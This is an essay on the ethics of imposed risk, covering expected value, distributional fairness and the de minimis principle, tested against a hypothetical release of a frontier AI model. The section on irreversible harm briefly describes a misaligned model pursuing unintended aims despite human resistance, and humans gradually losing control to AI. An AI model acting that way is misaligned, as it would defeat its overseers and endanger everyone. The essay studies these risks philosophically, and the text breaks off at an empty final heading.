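# The ethics of imposed risk and precaution, and whether they prepare students to reason about AI catastrophe

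## What it means to impose a risk, and a test case from AI

An imposed risk is a chance of harm that one party's decision creates for others, who may not have agreed to it. A motorist imposes a risk on pedestrians, and a factory that stores chlorine imposes one on the town around it. The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that asks when imposing such risks is permissible. The question is hard because on most days nobody gets hurt, yet the motorist and the factory owner have still imposed something on others. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, has written on the subject since the 1990s. In *Risk*, Hansson (2013) also asks whether the exposed person's consent justifies the exposure, and what makes the distribution of risks in a society fair.

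For a long time moral philosophers left questions about risk to decision theory, the formal study of how to choose well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (Hansson, 2007) describes the usual division of labour, in which ethics assesses acts whose results are known and decision theory then adds the probabilities. The entry gives a simple case that this division handles badly, comparing throwing a brick from a high building onto a person with throwing one down without checking whether anybody is below. The careless throw is wrong even if the brick lands on empty pavement, and it is hard to see how to account for that by multiplying the wrongness of the deliberate throw by a probability.

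### Five meanings of the word

Some of the confusion in debates about risk comes from the word itself. Hansson distinguishes five senses that are common in technical writing and illustrates each with smoking in a conference talk, *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000). Different arguments in risk ethics rely on different senses.

| "Risk" means | Example from smoking | Arguments that rely on this sense |
|---|---|---|
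| An unwanted event that may or may not occur | Lung cancer is a major risk for smokers | Mere possibility arguments, which reason from the bare fact that something could happen |
| The cause of such an event | Smoking is the most important health risk in industrialized countries | The precautionary principle, which concerns suspected sources of harm |
| The probability of such an event | The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is about 50% | Proposals to ignore very small risks, and limits on the risk that builds up over many decisions |
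| The expectation value: probability multiplied by severity | The total risk from smoking, in expected victims, exceeds that from any other cause that analysts have studied | Weighing risks against benefits by expected value |
| The fact that someone decides with known probabilities | Whether to smoke is a decision "under risk", because the odds of the diseases are well known | Disputes over whether anyone can calculate the danger from AI at all |

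The standard technical meaning of "risk" today is the expectation value. This usage entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power plants, and some analysts regard it as the only correct one. Hansson calls the attempt to impose one meaning on everybody a futile kind of "linguistic imperialism". In practice, different meanings lead to different judgments about the same risk. A manager who calls a risk small may mean that the harm is improbable, but an improbable harm can still have a large expectation value if it is big enough.

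Arguments from rights and consent fit none of the five senses of "risk" well, because they concern what one person does to another. Hansson points out that experts tend to treat the noun "a risk" as an object with a size, whereas the verb "to risk" describes something a person does. Members of the public often object to the act of gambling with an improbable disaster, and experts answer with figures about how improbable it is. Hansson thinks the public has a point. It matters, for example, whether a person who hopes to earn a fortune stakes his own life or someone else's, even if the probability and the number of lives are identical. An act of risking has an agent with intentions, and it distributes gains and dangers in a particular way. Multiplying probability by severity leaves these features out. The size of the risk still matters, since few people would object to a neighbour's act of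 risking if the chance of harm were one in a trillion.

### How much the decision-maker knows

Decision theorists say people decide under risk when they know the relevant probabilities, and under uncertainty when they know them only in part or not at all. An engineer who fits a valve with a long, well-documented failure record decides under risk, while one who fits a new type of valve, with only experts' guesses about how often it will fail, decides under uncertainty.

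Sometimes people lack much more than the probabilities. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) uses the term "great uncertainty" for cases where people do not know what their options are, what could follow from them, which experts to trust or how to value the outcomes. His example is the nanotechnology of the time. Critics feared self-replicating devices that would displace the human race, and enthusiasts promised machines in the bloodstream that would clear arteries. Nobody knew whether any of these devices could exist. Hansson observes that each camp saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions and played down the uncertainty in its own.

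These categories are less distinct than they look. Strictly speaking, only fair dice and coins have known probabilities, so an engineer who treats a failure rate as known is simplifying. This is usually harmless. But suppose a factory hall has three safety valves, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail, but that figure is worthless if a single fire can destroy them together. An engineer who relied on it would be treating the problem as a decision under risk while overlooking the uncertainty about whether the valves fail independently.

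### Who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) begins an ethical analysis by sorting people into three roles: those who decide, those who benefit and those who bear the risk. One person can hold several roles. A climber alone on a rock face holds all three, which may be why her climb raises few moral objections.

In engineering, these roles can easily fall to different people. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) applies the scheme to compact nuclear reactors built as modules in a factory and shipped to the buyer. A firm could buy one to power its own data centre and, because the reactor is small, put it near a city. The firm would then decide and benefit, while the city's residents would live with the chance of an accident, possibly without receiving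 any of the electricity.

To examine such a case, they use seven questions that Hansson developed with Hélène Hermansson. How much do the people at risk benefit from their exposure? Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair, and if not, could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? To what extent do the people at risk make the decision themselves, and do they have all the relevant information? Are some of them, such as small children, impossible to inform or consult? Does the decision-maker profit from other people's exposure? Answering these questions doesn't require a probability, so they remain usable under great uncertainty. But on their own they don't show how serious the exposure is, and so can't show that a resident who had no say over a nearly harmless installation has only a minor complaint.

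The same separation of roles exists in AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governing bodies such as regulators. Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem, since the parties most able to reduce the danger are not the ones it would hurt most.

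### Catastrophic, existential and irreversible harm

Most of the classic examples in risk ethics involve a handful of deaths. The harms people fear from advanced AI are far larger. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in grading harms by scope (how many people they affect) and severity (how badly they affect them). A global catastrophic risk, such as a large pandemic, is very high on both scales but short of the extreme on at least one. An existential risk is at the extreme of both. It threatens human extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as another asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs would.

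Researchers need thresholds to define catastrophe for surveys and policy. Saeri and colleagues set theirs at more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in financial loss, among other criteria. A single bad hurricane can cost 100 billion dollars, which is very different from a million deaths, and the team concedes that its thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, assuming no new safeguards, but this definition of catastrophe includes events far short of human extinction.

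Whether a harm is irreversible is separate from how large it is. One death is irreversible, but societies can rebuild after a world war that kills tens of millions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accordingly separates recoverable catastrophes from three permanent endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilization with no capacity left to rebuild it, and a loss of human influence over the future with no realistic way to regain it. In the third case, people might still be alive and even prosperous.

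An AI system could cause harm on this scale in several ways. People could misuse a capable model, for instance to develop a biological weapon. A model could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and could become able to act on those aims despite human resistance. Institutions could also hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people could no longer take back control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that none of these routes requires a conscious or hostile machine, but they also caution that evidence for one step along a route does not establish the whole route.

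### The release case

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) starts with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with his two closest family members when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether they should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström says any sane passenger would decline.

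Suppose that a company has trained an AI model more capable than any it has sold before. Customers and the company would benefit from it. The model might also cause a catastrophe, and informed people disagree about how likely that is. Everyone on Earth would bear the risk, including billions who never use the product. The company and its competitors will also have to decide whether to release their next models, so even small risks could add up. This is the release case, a general version of one Häggström built around a particular company and product.

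Häggström names three ways the AI case differs from the taxi case. First, the passenger knows the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from the model. Second, the stakes are vastly greater, because a useful AI model does far more good than saving five minutes, and it puts eight billion lives at risk rather than four. Third, the driver asked his passengers for permission, but the company has not asked the people it puts at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give the company a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

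He is surely right about permission. The missing probability is a weaker reason for restraint, because an unknown figure could turn out to be below 1% as easily as above it. It supports restraint only for someone who already accepts that ignorance should make a decision-maker more careful, and that claim needs its own defence. The larger stakes count both for and against restraint, since the possible benefit has grown along with the possible harm.

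Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites several, including 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in 2023 and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. These people were answering different questions, and none was estimating the danger of a single release. Häggström adds that users keep discovering new abilities in leading models for months after they go on sale. A company that cannot list what its product can do is deciding under something close to great uncertainty.

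He finds one precedent in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Before the first test in July 1945, its physicists could not entirely rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them examined the problem and found ignition very unlikely, though their report called for further work. The test went ahead. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, but the people in charge did not know this at the time, so it does not settle whether they acted rightly.

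In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to reckless driving. He notes that some 170,000 people die every day and that advanced AI might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. On this view, no option is safe. Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent and takes too little account of what people want besides their own well-being.

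The three roles show where the surgery comparison fails. The same heart patient decides, stands to benefit and bears the risk, whereas in the release case a few executives decide for everybody else. Bostrom is also writing about a technology that might end ageing, and a company's next model will normally offer its customers less than that. The company can also delay the release or restrict access, so it doesn't have to choose between releasing the model now and giving it up for good. Still, Bostrom is right that withholding a useful model can lead to deaths, and any assessment of the release case has to include the people who would die.

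What should the company do under each of the main approaches to risk: weighing risks by expected value, ignoring very small risks, respecting rights and consent, and taking precautions? Can students who have learned these approaches apply them to a case like this one?

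## Weighing harms by their probability

One widely used answer is that the company should list the release's possible outcomes, weight each by its probability, and go ahead if the expected good exceeds the expected harm. Safety engineers and economists routinely work this way. Many utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, think morality requires it whenever outcomes are uncertain.

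What they compare is expected value. For an act with three possible outcomes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes it as

p(x₁)·u(x₁) + p(x₂)·u(x₂) + p(x₃)·u(x₃)

Here p(x) is the probability of an outcome and u(x) is its value, which is negative for a harm. For a single possible accident, this is probability times severity. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing fifty people means 0.05 expected deaths, so it is half as bad as a 1-in-10 chance of killing one person.

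### The case for weighing

The usual argument for weighing harms by their probability is that chance variations largely cancel out in the long run. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, about a hundred more people will actually die each year if seat belts are optional, so a government that wants fewer deaths can safely choose the option with fewer expected deaths.

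Weighing also keeps a society from wasting resources. Suppose a government spends 10 million dollars per life saved on rail safety while neglecting road repairs that would save a life for 1 million. By moving the money, it could save ten people for each one it saves now. Hansson is wary of applying one standard everywhere, which he calls the "technocratic dream", because safety measures have other purposes and effects. Road safety depends on town planning, for example, and mammography depends on how a country organizes preventive medicine. This is a good reason to count more effects, but it does not obviously justify paying ten times as much to save a life.

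Finally, when harms are weighed by their probability, every death counts the same. But societies spend far more on rescuing trapped miners than on preventing an equal number of deaths among people nobody can identify. Hansson concedes that this preference is not easy to defend, since the suffering seems to be the same.

The long-run argument doesn't apply to the release case. Chance variations cancel out only over many events. A government that faces a single choice between a 0.001 chance of fifty deaths and a 0.1 chance of one death can't know which option will kill fewer people. It could still choose by expected value as part of a policy that covers many such decisions, but Hansson notes that some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are too large for any number of other decisions to balance out. After human extinction there would be no other decisions. Anyone who weighs the release by expected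 value therefore has to rely on the arguments from consistency and the equal worth of lives.

Weighing harms by their probability rules out any extra caution about catastrophes, though people sometimes assume that it exaggerates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty will. Someone who uses this method and counts deaths equally must choose the second risk, because it carries 0.0005 expected deaths and the first carries 0.001, even if she would gladly accept more expected deaths to avoid a disaster.

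### The release case in numbers

Suppose a company's new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Häggström multiplies that chance by 8 billion people to get 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Either everybody dies or nobody does, so the company can use the figure of 8,000 only to compare this gamble with other harms and benefits.

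Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. If they count as much as people alive today, the same one-in-a-million chance means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the present population. In *Existential Risk* (2013), Bostrom explains that such sums assume that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Some philosophers reject the last assumption, because failing to create a happy person seems to wrong nobody. Häggström has some sympathy for the larger sum but considers it unnecessary to the argument, since the threat to people now alive is reason enough to act.

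To reach a decision, the company has to set these figures against the benefits. Let p be the probability that the release causes the catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and B the expected benefit of releasing. The release has positive expected value only if

pL < B

or, equivalently, p < B/L. If the model would save 100,000 lives through better medicine, and the company counts only people alive today, p must be below 100,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 80,000. With 10¹⁶ lives in the loss, the limit falls to 1 in 100 billion. It rises again if the model would also protect future people, say by lowering some other risk of extinction, because B then grows on the same scale as L.

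Both p and B are differences from what would happen otherwise. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model anyway, the company adds less danger by releasing its own, but also less benefit.

Deaths that AI might prevent belong in B. Worldwide, 170,000 people die each day, or 8,000 about every 70 minutes. Suppose the model would lead to treatments that prevent 1% of all deaths, or 1,700 a day. Having those treatments five days earlier would save 8,500 people, which outweighs the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive. If the company held the model back for six months of testing, about 300,000 people would die whom the treatments would have saved. The testing would be worth it only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by at least about 1 in 26,000.

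### Does waiting cost lives?

Bostrom makes a serious case that it does. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, if it goes well, gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability p, it still raises expected remaining life as long as

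(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97%. This is the break-even condition again, with a huge benefit: success adds 1,360 years to each life and failure takes away 40. Almost everything depends on those 1,360 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a life, the limit would be one in three.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should launch at a 97% risk. Researchers can make the technology safer before launch, so he also calculates how long to wait. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, his basic timing formula gives a delay of about eight months. After that, people would lose more from dying during the wait than they would gain from the extra safety. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. These models leave out future generations, and Bostrom wrote in reply to criticism that he would not endorse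 this view all things considered.

In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, the essayist Brian Tomasik reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by the same method. He argues that even a plain expected-value calculation favors developing an unprecedented technology, such as molecular nanotechnology, slowly and carefully. If it works, people can use it for billions of years, so there is no hurry, but a bad mistake could increase suffering indefinitely. If the benefits would last a billion years, lowering the chance of losing them by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. His one reservation is that careful developers can't go so slowly that careless ones overtake them.

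The disagreement is mostly about whom to count. A woman of eighty may die before the cure arrives if it is delayed by ten years, and if only living people matter, such losses are most of the harm of waiting. If future generations matter as much, her loss is tiny compared with the risk that there will be no future generations. An ordinary new model offers smaller benefits, which strengthens the case for caution on either view.

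### Who gains and who bears the danger

Hansson calls the rule that total benefits must outweigh total risks the "weighing principle", and objects that anyone who follows it disregards persons. His example is a polluting factory in Sweden. The principle permits the factory because the country as a whole gains more from it than it loses in health, even though the neighbours breathe all the pollution and receive only a small share of the gain. The total would be the same if the people who gained were also the people who suffered. Hansson contrasts this with mainstream economics, which doesn't allow one person's gain to make up for another's loss. When both rules are applied, a poor woman has no claim on her rich neighbours' money if they object, but they may expose her to danger against her will if they profit enough from it.

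Hansson gives a stronger example in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, a gas leak in a chemical factory. Only one repairman can fix it, and he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to let the gas out, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the manager sends the repairman and 10 if the manager releases the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair.

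Perhaps, but ten expected deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version in which the expected deaths are closer. Either one person faces a 90% chance of death, or a hundred people face a 1% chance each. The expected deaths are now 0.9 and 1, and sparing the individual seems much more reasonable here. So it appears that fairness matters in itself but can be outweighed by a large enough difference in expected deaths.

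A defender of weighing can accept this and include the weight in the sum. Economists already have a method, distributional weighting, that counts a dollar for more if it goes to a poorer person. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) discusses the US government's November 2023 guidance for assessing regulations, which let agencies use such weights. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) is by a former Food and Drug Administration employee who in 2024 took part in the first analysis of this kind to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to Lisa Robinson, a researcher at Harvard, the Trump administration rescinded the guidance in January 2025.

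Suppose the factory brings the country 100 million dollars and does 60 million dollars' worth of damage to its neighbours' health. If the neighbours are poor enough for each dollar to count double, the damage comes to 120 million and the factory fails the test. But these weights depend on income, and Hansson's complaint would apply even if the neighbours were rich, because they would still be exposed to danger for other people's profit. An analyst could add a further weight for that, but its size would have to come from an argument about fairness, which can't be derived from the expected values.

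Extinction would kill the company's directors along with everyone else, so no single group bears the whole risk of the release, as the neighbours do with the factory. The benefits are less equal, because owners and paying customers would get them first. Giving extra weight to the worst off might still favour a faster release. Bostrom argues that it shortens the best delay, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from a gamble on superintelligence. However, giving their interests more weight doesn't establish whether they would agree to the gamble.

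### Tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

Expected value has a different problem when there is no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. In Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth more than any finite pleasure they would give up. By similar reasoning, anyone who can describe a large enough prize or disaster could dictate what other people do, however unlikely the story is.

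In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that theories other than expected value also have a problem with tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers swap after swap, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%.

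| Swaps accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Probability that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 | about 3.7 × 10⁹⁹⁹ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ | about 1.9 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ |

Every swap looks like an improvement, yet someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. On a reckless theory, one should accept the whole series, trading a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. On a timid theory, one should refuse some swap to avoid a tiny drop in probability, no matter how much larger the prize becomes. The only alternative is to reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Expected value theory is reckless unless value has an upper limit, because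 for any probability p, a prize worth more than 1/p times the certain good has the higher expected value.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity also has unwelcome consequences. Suppose a rescue has a 10% chance of going ahead, in which case it saves 1,000 people. It would surely be better if, when it went ahead, it had a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. Each further step multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one life off the smaller. After 1,000 steps, the rescue has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who accepts every step has to prefer this to the original 10% chance, but a timid theory can rule out that preference.

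In the version for harms, a reckless theory recommends accepting a certain, terrible loss to avoid a minute chance of a far greater one. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, harder to defend here, because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 expected deaths seriously but won't condemn a release on that basis alone, because it comes from multiplying a very small probability, one in a million, by a very large loss. He may be too cautious, since people often act on small probabilities. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that it is hard to find a view that undermines common efforts to protect the long-term future without also undermining wearing a seat belt or building safer nuclear reactors.

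If only living people count, the loss also cannot exceed about 8 billion deaths. At a probability of one in 10³⁰, which Häggström considers too small to worry about, that many deaths, or even 10¹⁶, come to practically nothing in expectation. But some of the far larger populations that Bostrom derives from the settlement of other galaxies yield trillions of expected deaths even at that probability. Häggström remarks that nobody who took such calculations literally could cross a street. Unlike a company that counts only the living, one that counts every possible descendant would need some principled limit, such as a rule for ignoring very small probabilities.

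### What the company needs to know

To apply the break-even condition, the company has to estimate p. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, sees no obstacle to this in principle. He treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief and argues that utilitarians don't need a separate category for cases where the odds are unclear. Hansson doubts that people can always reason this way, because nobody can keep track of a probability for every belief. People treat most things as settled and reopen a question when the stakes rise. A man who has checked a revolver will say he knows it is empty, but still object if someone points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. Baron could reply that the man is weighing the risk quite well, since even a tiny chance of a bullet matters when he could lose his life and has nothing to gain.

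Disagreement about p can matter a great deal. Suppose the company is 90% confident in experts who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, and 10% confident in others who put it at one in a thousand. The weighted probability is about one in ten thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the pessimists' estimate. With 8 billion lives at stake, that means about 800,000 expected deaths. The company therefore needs strong grounds for thinking the pessimists are wrong before it acts on the estimate it finds most plausible.

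Testing could supply some of those grounds. In one of Bostrom's models, developers who don't know how dangerous their system is test it repeatedly, and its chance of failing each test equals its actual risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they couldn't confirm that a risk is below 1 in 80,000.

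For a model that would save 100,000 lives, the company has to meet that standard, which would require much better evidence than such tests provide. If p were as high as 10%, the release would carry 800 million expected deaths, more than occur worldwide in twelve years. But a director who expected the model to end ageing, and who counted only people now alive, could accept even that risk. Another director might agree with her about the danger and still vote against the release, because he expects less from the model or also counts the people who would never be born if everyone died.

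## Ignoring risks that are very small

The company could avoid multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss if it had a good reason to ignore very small risks. Risk analysts call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore, after a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Under the de minimis principle, a decision-maker may ignore such a risk, or at least treat it very differently from larger ones.

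People disagree about what makes a risk small enough to ignore. The philosopher Martin Peterson counts a risk as negligible if its probability is below some limit, however bad the outcome would be. Joseph Fiksel, who wrote about risk regulation in the 1980s, applies the limit to the expected harm instead. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) rejects both versions.

The choice between them matters for the release case. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody is below a probability limit of, say, one in 100,000. But its expected harm is the 8,000 deaths that Häggström calculated, far above any sensible limit on expected harm. So only Peterson's version avoids the problem of tiny probabilities and enormous outcomes.

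Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects from a medicine, after considering them, because she expects it to cure her. When a risk is ignored, it is left out of consideration from the start, so nobody asks how bad the harm would be, who would suffer it or what it would take to prevent it.

### Why ignore anything?

People often ignore small risks. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith 2022) gives the example of a cook who considers driving to the shop for a missing ingredient. He thinks about how long it will take and whether the shop is open, but probably not about the risk of killing somebody on the way, though he knows that drivers sometimes do. American regulators also ignore some small risks. According to *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007), the Environmental Protection Agency doesn't require the clean-up of an inactive waste site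 that adds less than one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer.

The practical argument for ignoring very small risks is that attention is limited. A toxicologist could draw infinitely many curves relating the dose of a chemical to its effect, and she can't examine them all. Adler thinks this is the best defence of the rule, but he doesn't think it justifies much. A decision-maker with unlimited time and brainpower would have no use for the rule, since leaving out outcomes sometimes leads to a worse choice than the full calculation would. Real officials need shortcuts, but Adler finds no good way to tell which ones are sound. To check whether the effort a shortcut saves outweighs the harm from worse decisions, an agency would have to do the long analysis it wanted to avoid.

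He also describes a case in which it doesn't seem to matter how small the risk is. Someone plays Russian roulette with another person, for thrills, using a bomb with a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding. If it explodes, the player has surely wronged the victim, even though regulators routinely ignore risks ten times as large.

Smith thinks people may ignore some risks even when considering them would take no effort. Suppose a stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if he refuses. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real, and the resulting war would kill several billion people, then keeping the wallet causes several deaths in expectation, so to maximize expected value the man should hand it over. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is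 at stake.

Ignoring risks below a probability limit gives the answer most people want about the wallet. It also makes a lot depend on the exact limit, because the billions of threatened deaths still count in full when the probability is just above it.

### Where to put the limit

Peterson considered three ways of setting the limit and rejected all of them. One is to ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks are serious, such as that from radon, a radioactive gas found in the ground. Many man-made risks, including the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, also have no natural counterpart.

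Another proposal is to ignore a risk if scientists could never establish afterwards whether it had done any harm. Peterson answers this with an example from Hansson, who imagines three substances, each of which gives cancer to an extra 0.5% of the 1,000 people exposed to it.

| Substance | Disease | Cases without exposure | Cases with exposure | What researchers can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
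| A | A rare liver cancer | About 0 | 5 | Each individual victim |
| B | Leukaemia | 10 | 15 | A rise in the number of cases, but not which patients are the extra ones |
| C | Lung cancer | 100 | 105 | Nothing |

Chance alone would produce 105 or more lung cancers nearly one time in three, so nobody could tell that substance C had done anything. Hansson slightly overstates how detectable the effect of B is, since in a group of only 1,000 people chance would produce 15 or more cases of leukaemia about one time in twelve. In a group of 5,000, the rise in leukaemia would be clear, but the effect of C would still be indistinguishable from chance. C gives cancer to exactly as many people as A does, and its effect goes unnoticed only because lung cancer was already common.

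Undetectable risks can also be quite large. Hansson gives a rule of thumb that studies of human populations reliably detect an increase in risk only if it is at least about a tenth of the existing risk. The lifetime risk of dying from a common disease such as lung cancer or coronary disease is around 10%, so a substance could kill nearly one person in a hundred without anybody finding out. People usually propose ignoring a fatal risk only if it is below one in 100,000 or one in a million, which is at least a thousand times lower.

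The remaining option is to set a numerical threshold, but Peterson objects that any exact figure is arbitrary, because nobody can explain why a risk of 1 in a million should be negligible and a risk of 1.00001 in a million should not. He settles for a vague limit instead. The word "tall" has no exact boundary either, but people can still pick out clear cases, and Peterson thinks nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible.

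Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on how many people face it. In a world of 10²⁰ people, a one-in-a-trillion risk to each would kill about 100 million. In a village of 100, a lifetime risk to each of one in 10,000 would probably never kill anybody. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* gives a more realistic comparison. If 1,000 people each face a yearly risk of one in a million, the expected toll is one death in a thousand years. If all 230 million people in a country face the same risk, the expected toll is 230 deaths a year. So the limit below which a risk can be ignored has to vary with the size of the population, and somebody has to decide which population to count.

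### Town by town, or everyone at once

Suppose a new chemical gives each person who lives near it a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and 5,000 towns of 1,000 people must each decide whether to allow it. The chance that anybody in a given town will die is about one in a thousand. If each council considers that small enough to ignore, all 5,000 will allow the chemical, and the chance that it kills somebody will be more than 99%. Lundgren and Stefánsson think that nobody can call a nearly certain death negligible, so a defender of the principle ought to consider the risk to the whole population.

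But then, they argue, nobody can use the principle. A regulator would have to count everyone exposed to the chemical in later decades, and also include the risks from other chemicals that she and her successors will approve. She can't know most of this, and learning it would take far more work than the principle was supposed to save. Defenders of the principle therefore have to choose between applying it locally, which lets people ignore deaths that are almost sure to happen, and applying it globally, which no real decision-maker can do.

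The claim about global use seems too strong. A regulator could estimate roughly how many chemicals she will approve and set the limit low enough to account for them all. This would involve guesswork, but so does much of what regulators do. Lundgren and Stefánsson are still right that she can't tell whether a risk is negligible by looking at it alone.

### Two paints for a playground

Their other argument applies even if everybody agrees on the limit. An analyst has to rank two paints for a playground by their health effects alone. Paint A is harmless. Paint B contains a chemical that can cause cancer, but only in children with a very rare condition. In the matrix below, s1, s2 and s3 are ways the world could turn out, and a child with the condition comes to the playground only in s3. The numbers only rank the results, with 1 better than −1.

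| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paint B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Paint A does at least as well as paint B in every state and better in one. Decision theorists call this statewise dominance, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify choosing the dominated option. But if s3 is improbable enough to ignore, the analyst has to disregard the last column, and the paints are then equally good. She would have no reason to pick the harmless one even if both cost the same.

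This is a problem only for people who ignore small risks completely. An analyst who gives such risks less attention can still prefer paint A. Ignoring them completely also causes problems other than dominance. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that anyone who ignores all states below a certain probability will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and won't care how bad the outcomes in those states are.

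### Does better knowledge help?

Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle as useful for handling risk in practice. They observe that the dispute has mostly relied on probability-based frameworks, and they also consider approaches to risk that center on uncertainty.

Whether it is reasonable to ignore a small risk might depend on how good the evidence for its probability is. Imagine a gambler who has excellent evidence that one coin is fair and knows only that another has either two heads or two tails. Her probability of heads is one half for both coins, but she has much firmer grounds for it with the fair coin. Similarly, a company might ignore a one-in-a-million risk if the figure came from decades of accident records, but not if it was a guess. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* draws a related distinction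 between outcomes that have a low objective chance and outcomes to which people give a low probability because they are uncertain.

Lundgren and Stefánsson had anticipated this kind of defence. They wrote that whatever level of knowledge someone requires, the same problems arise for the risks that meet it. Being certain that the risk was one in a million would not help the 5,000 councils. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022), they answered Aven and Seif by clarifying the dilemma about local and global use. So a knowledge requirement doesn't save the principle. It would prevent one abuse of it, though, because a company with no record of comparable releases could not dismiss a possible catastrophe based on its own guess.

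### Abnormal outcomes

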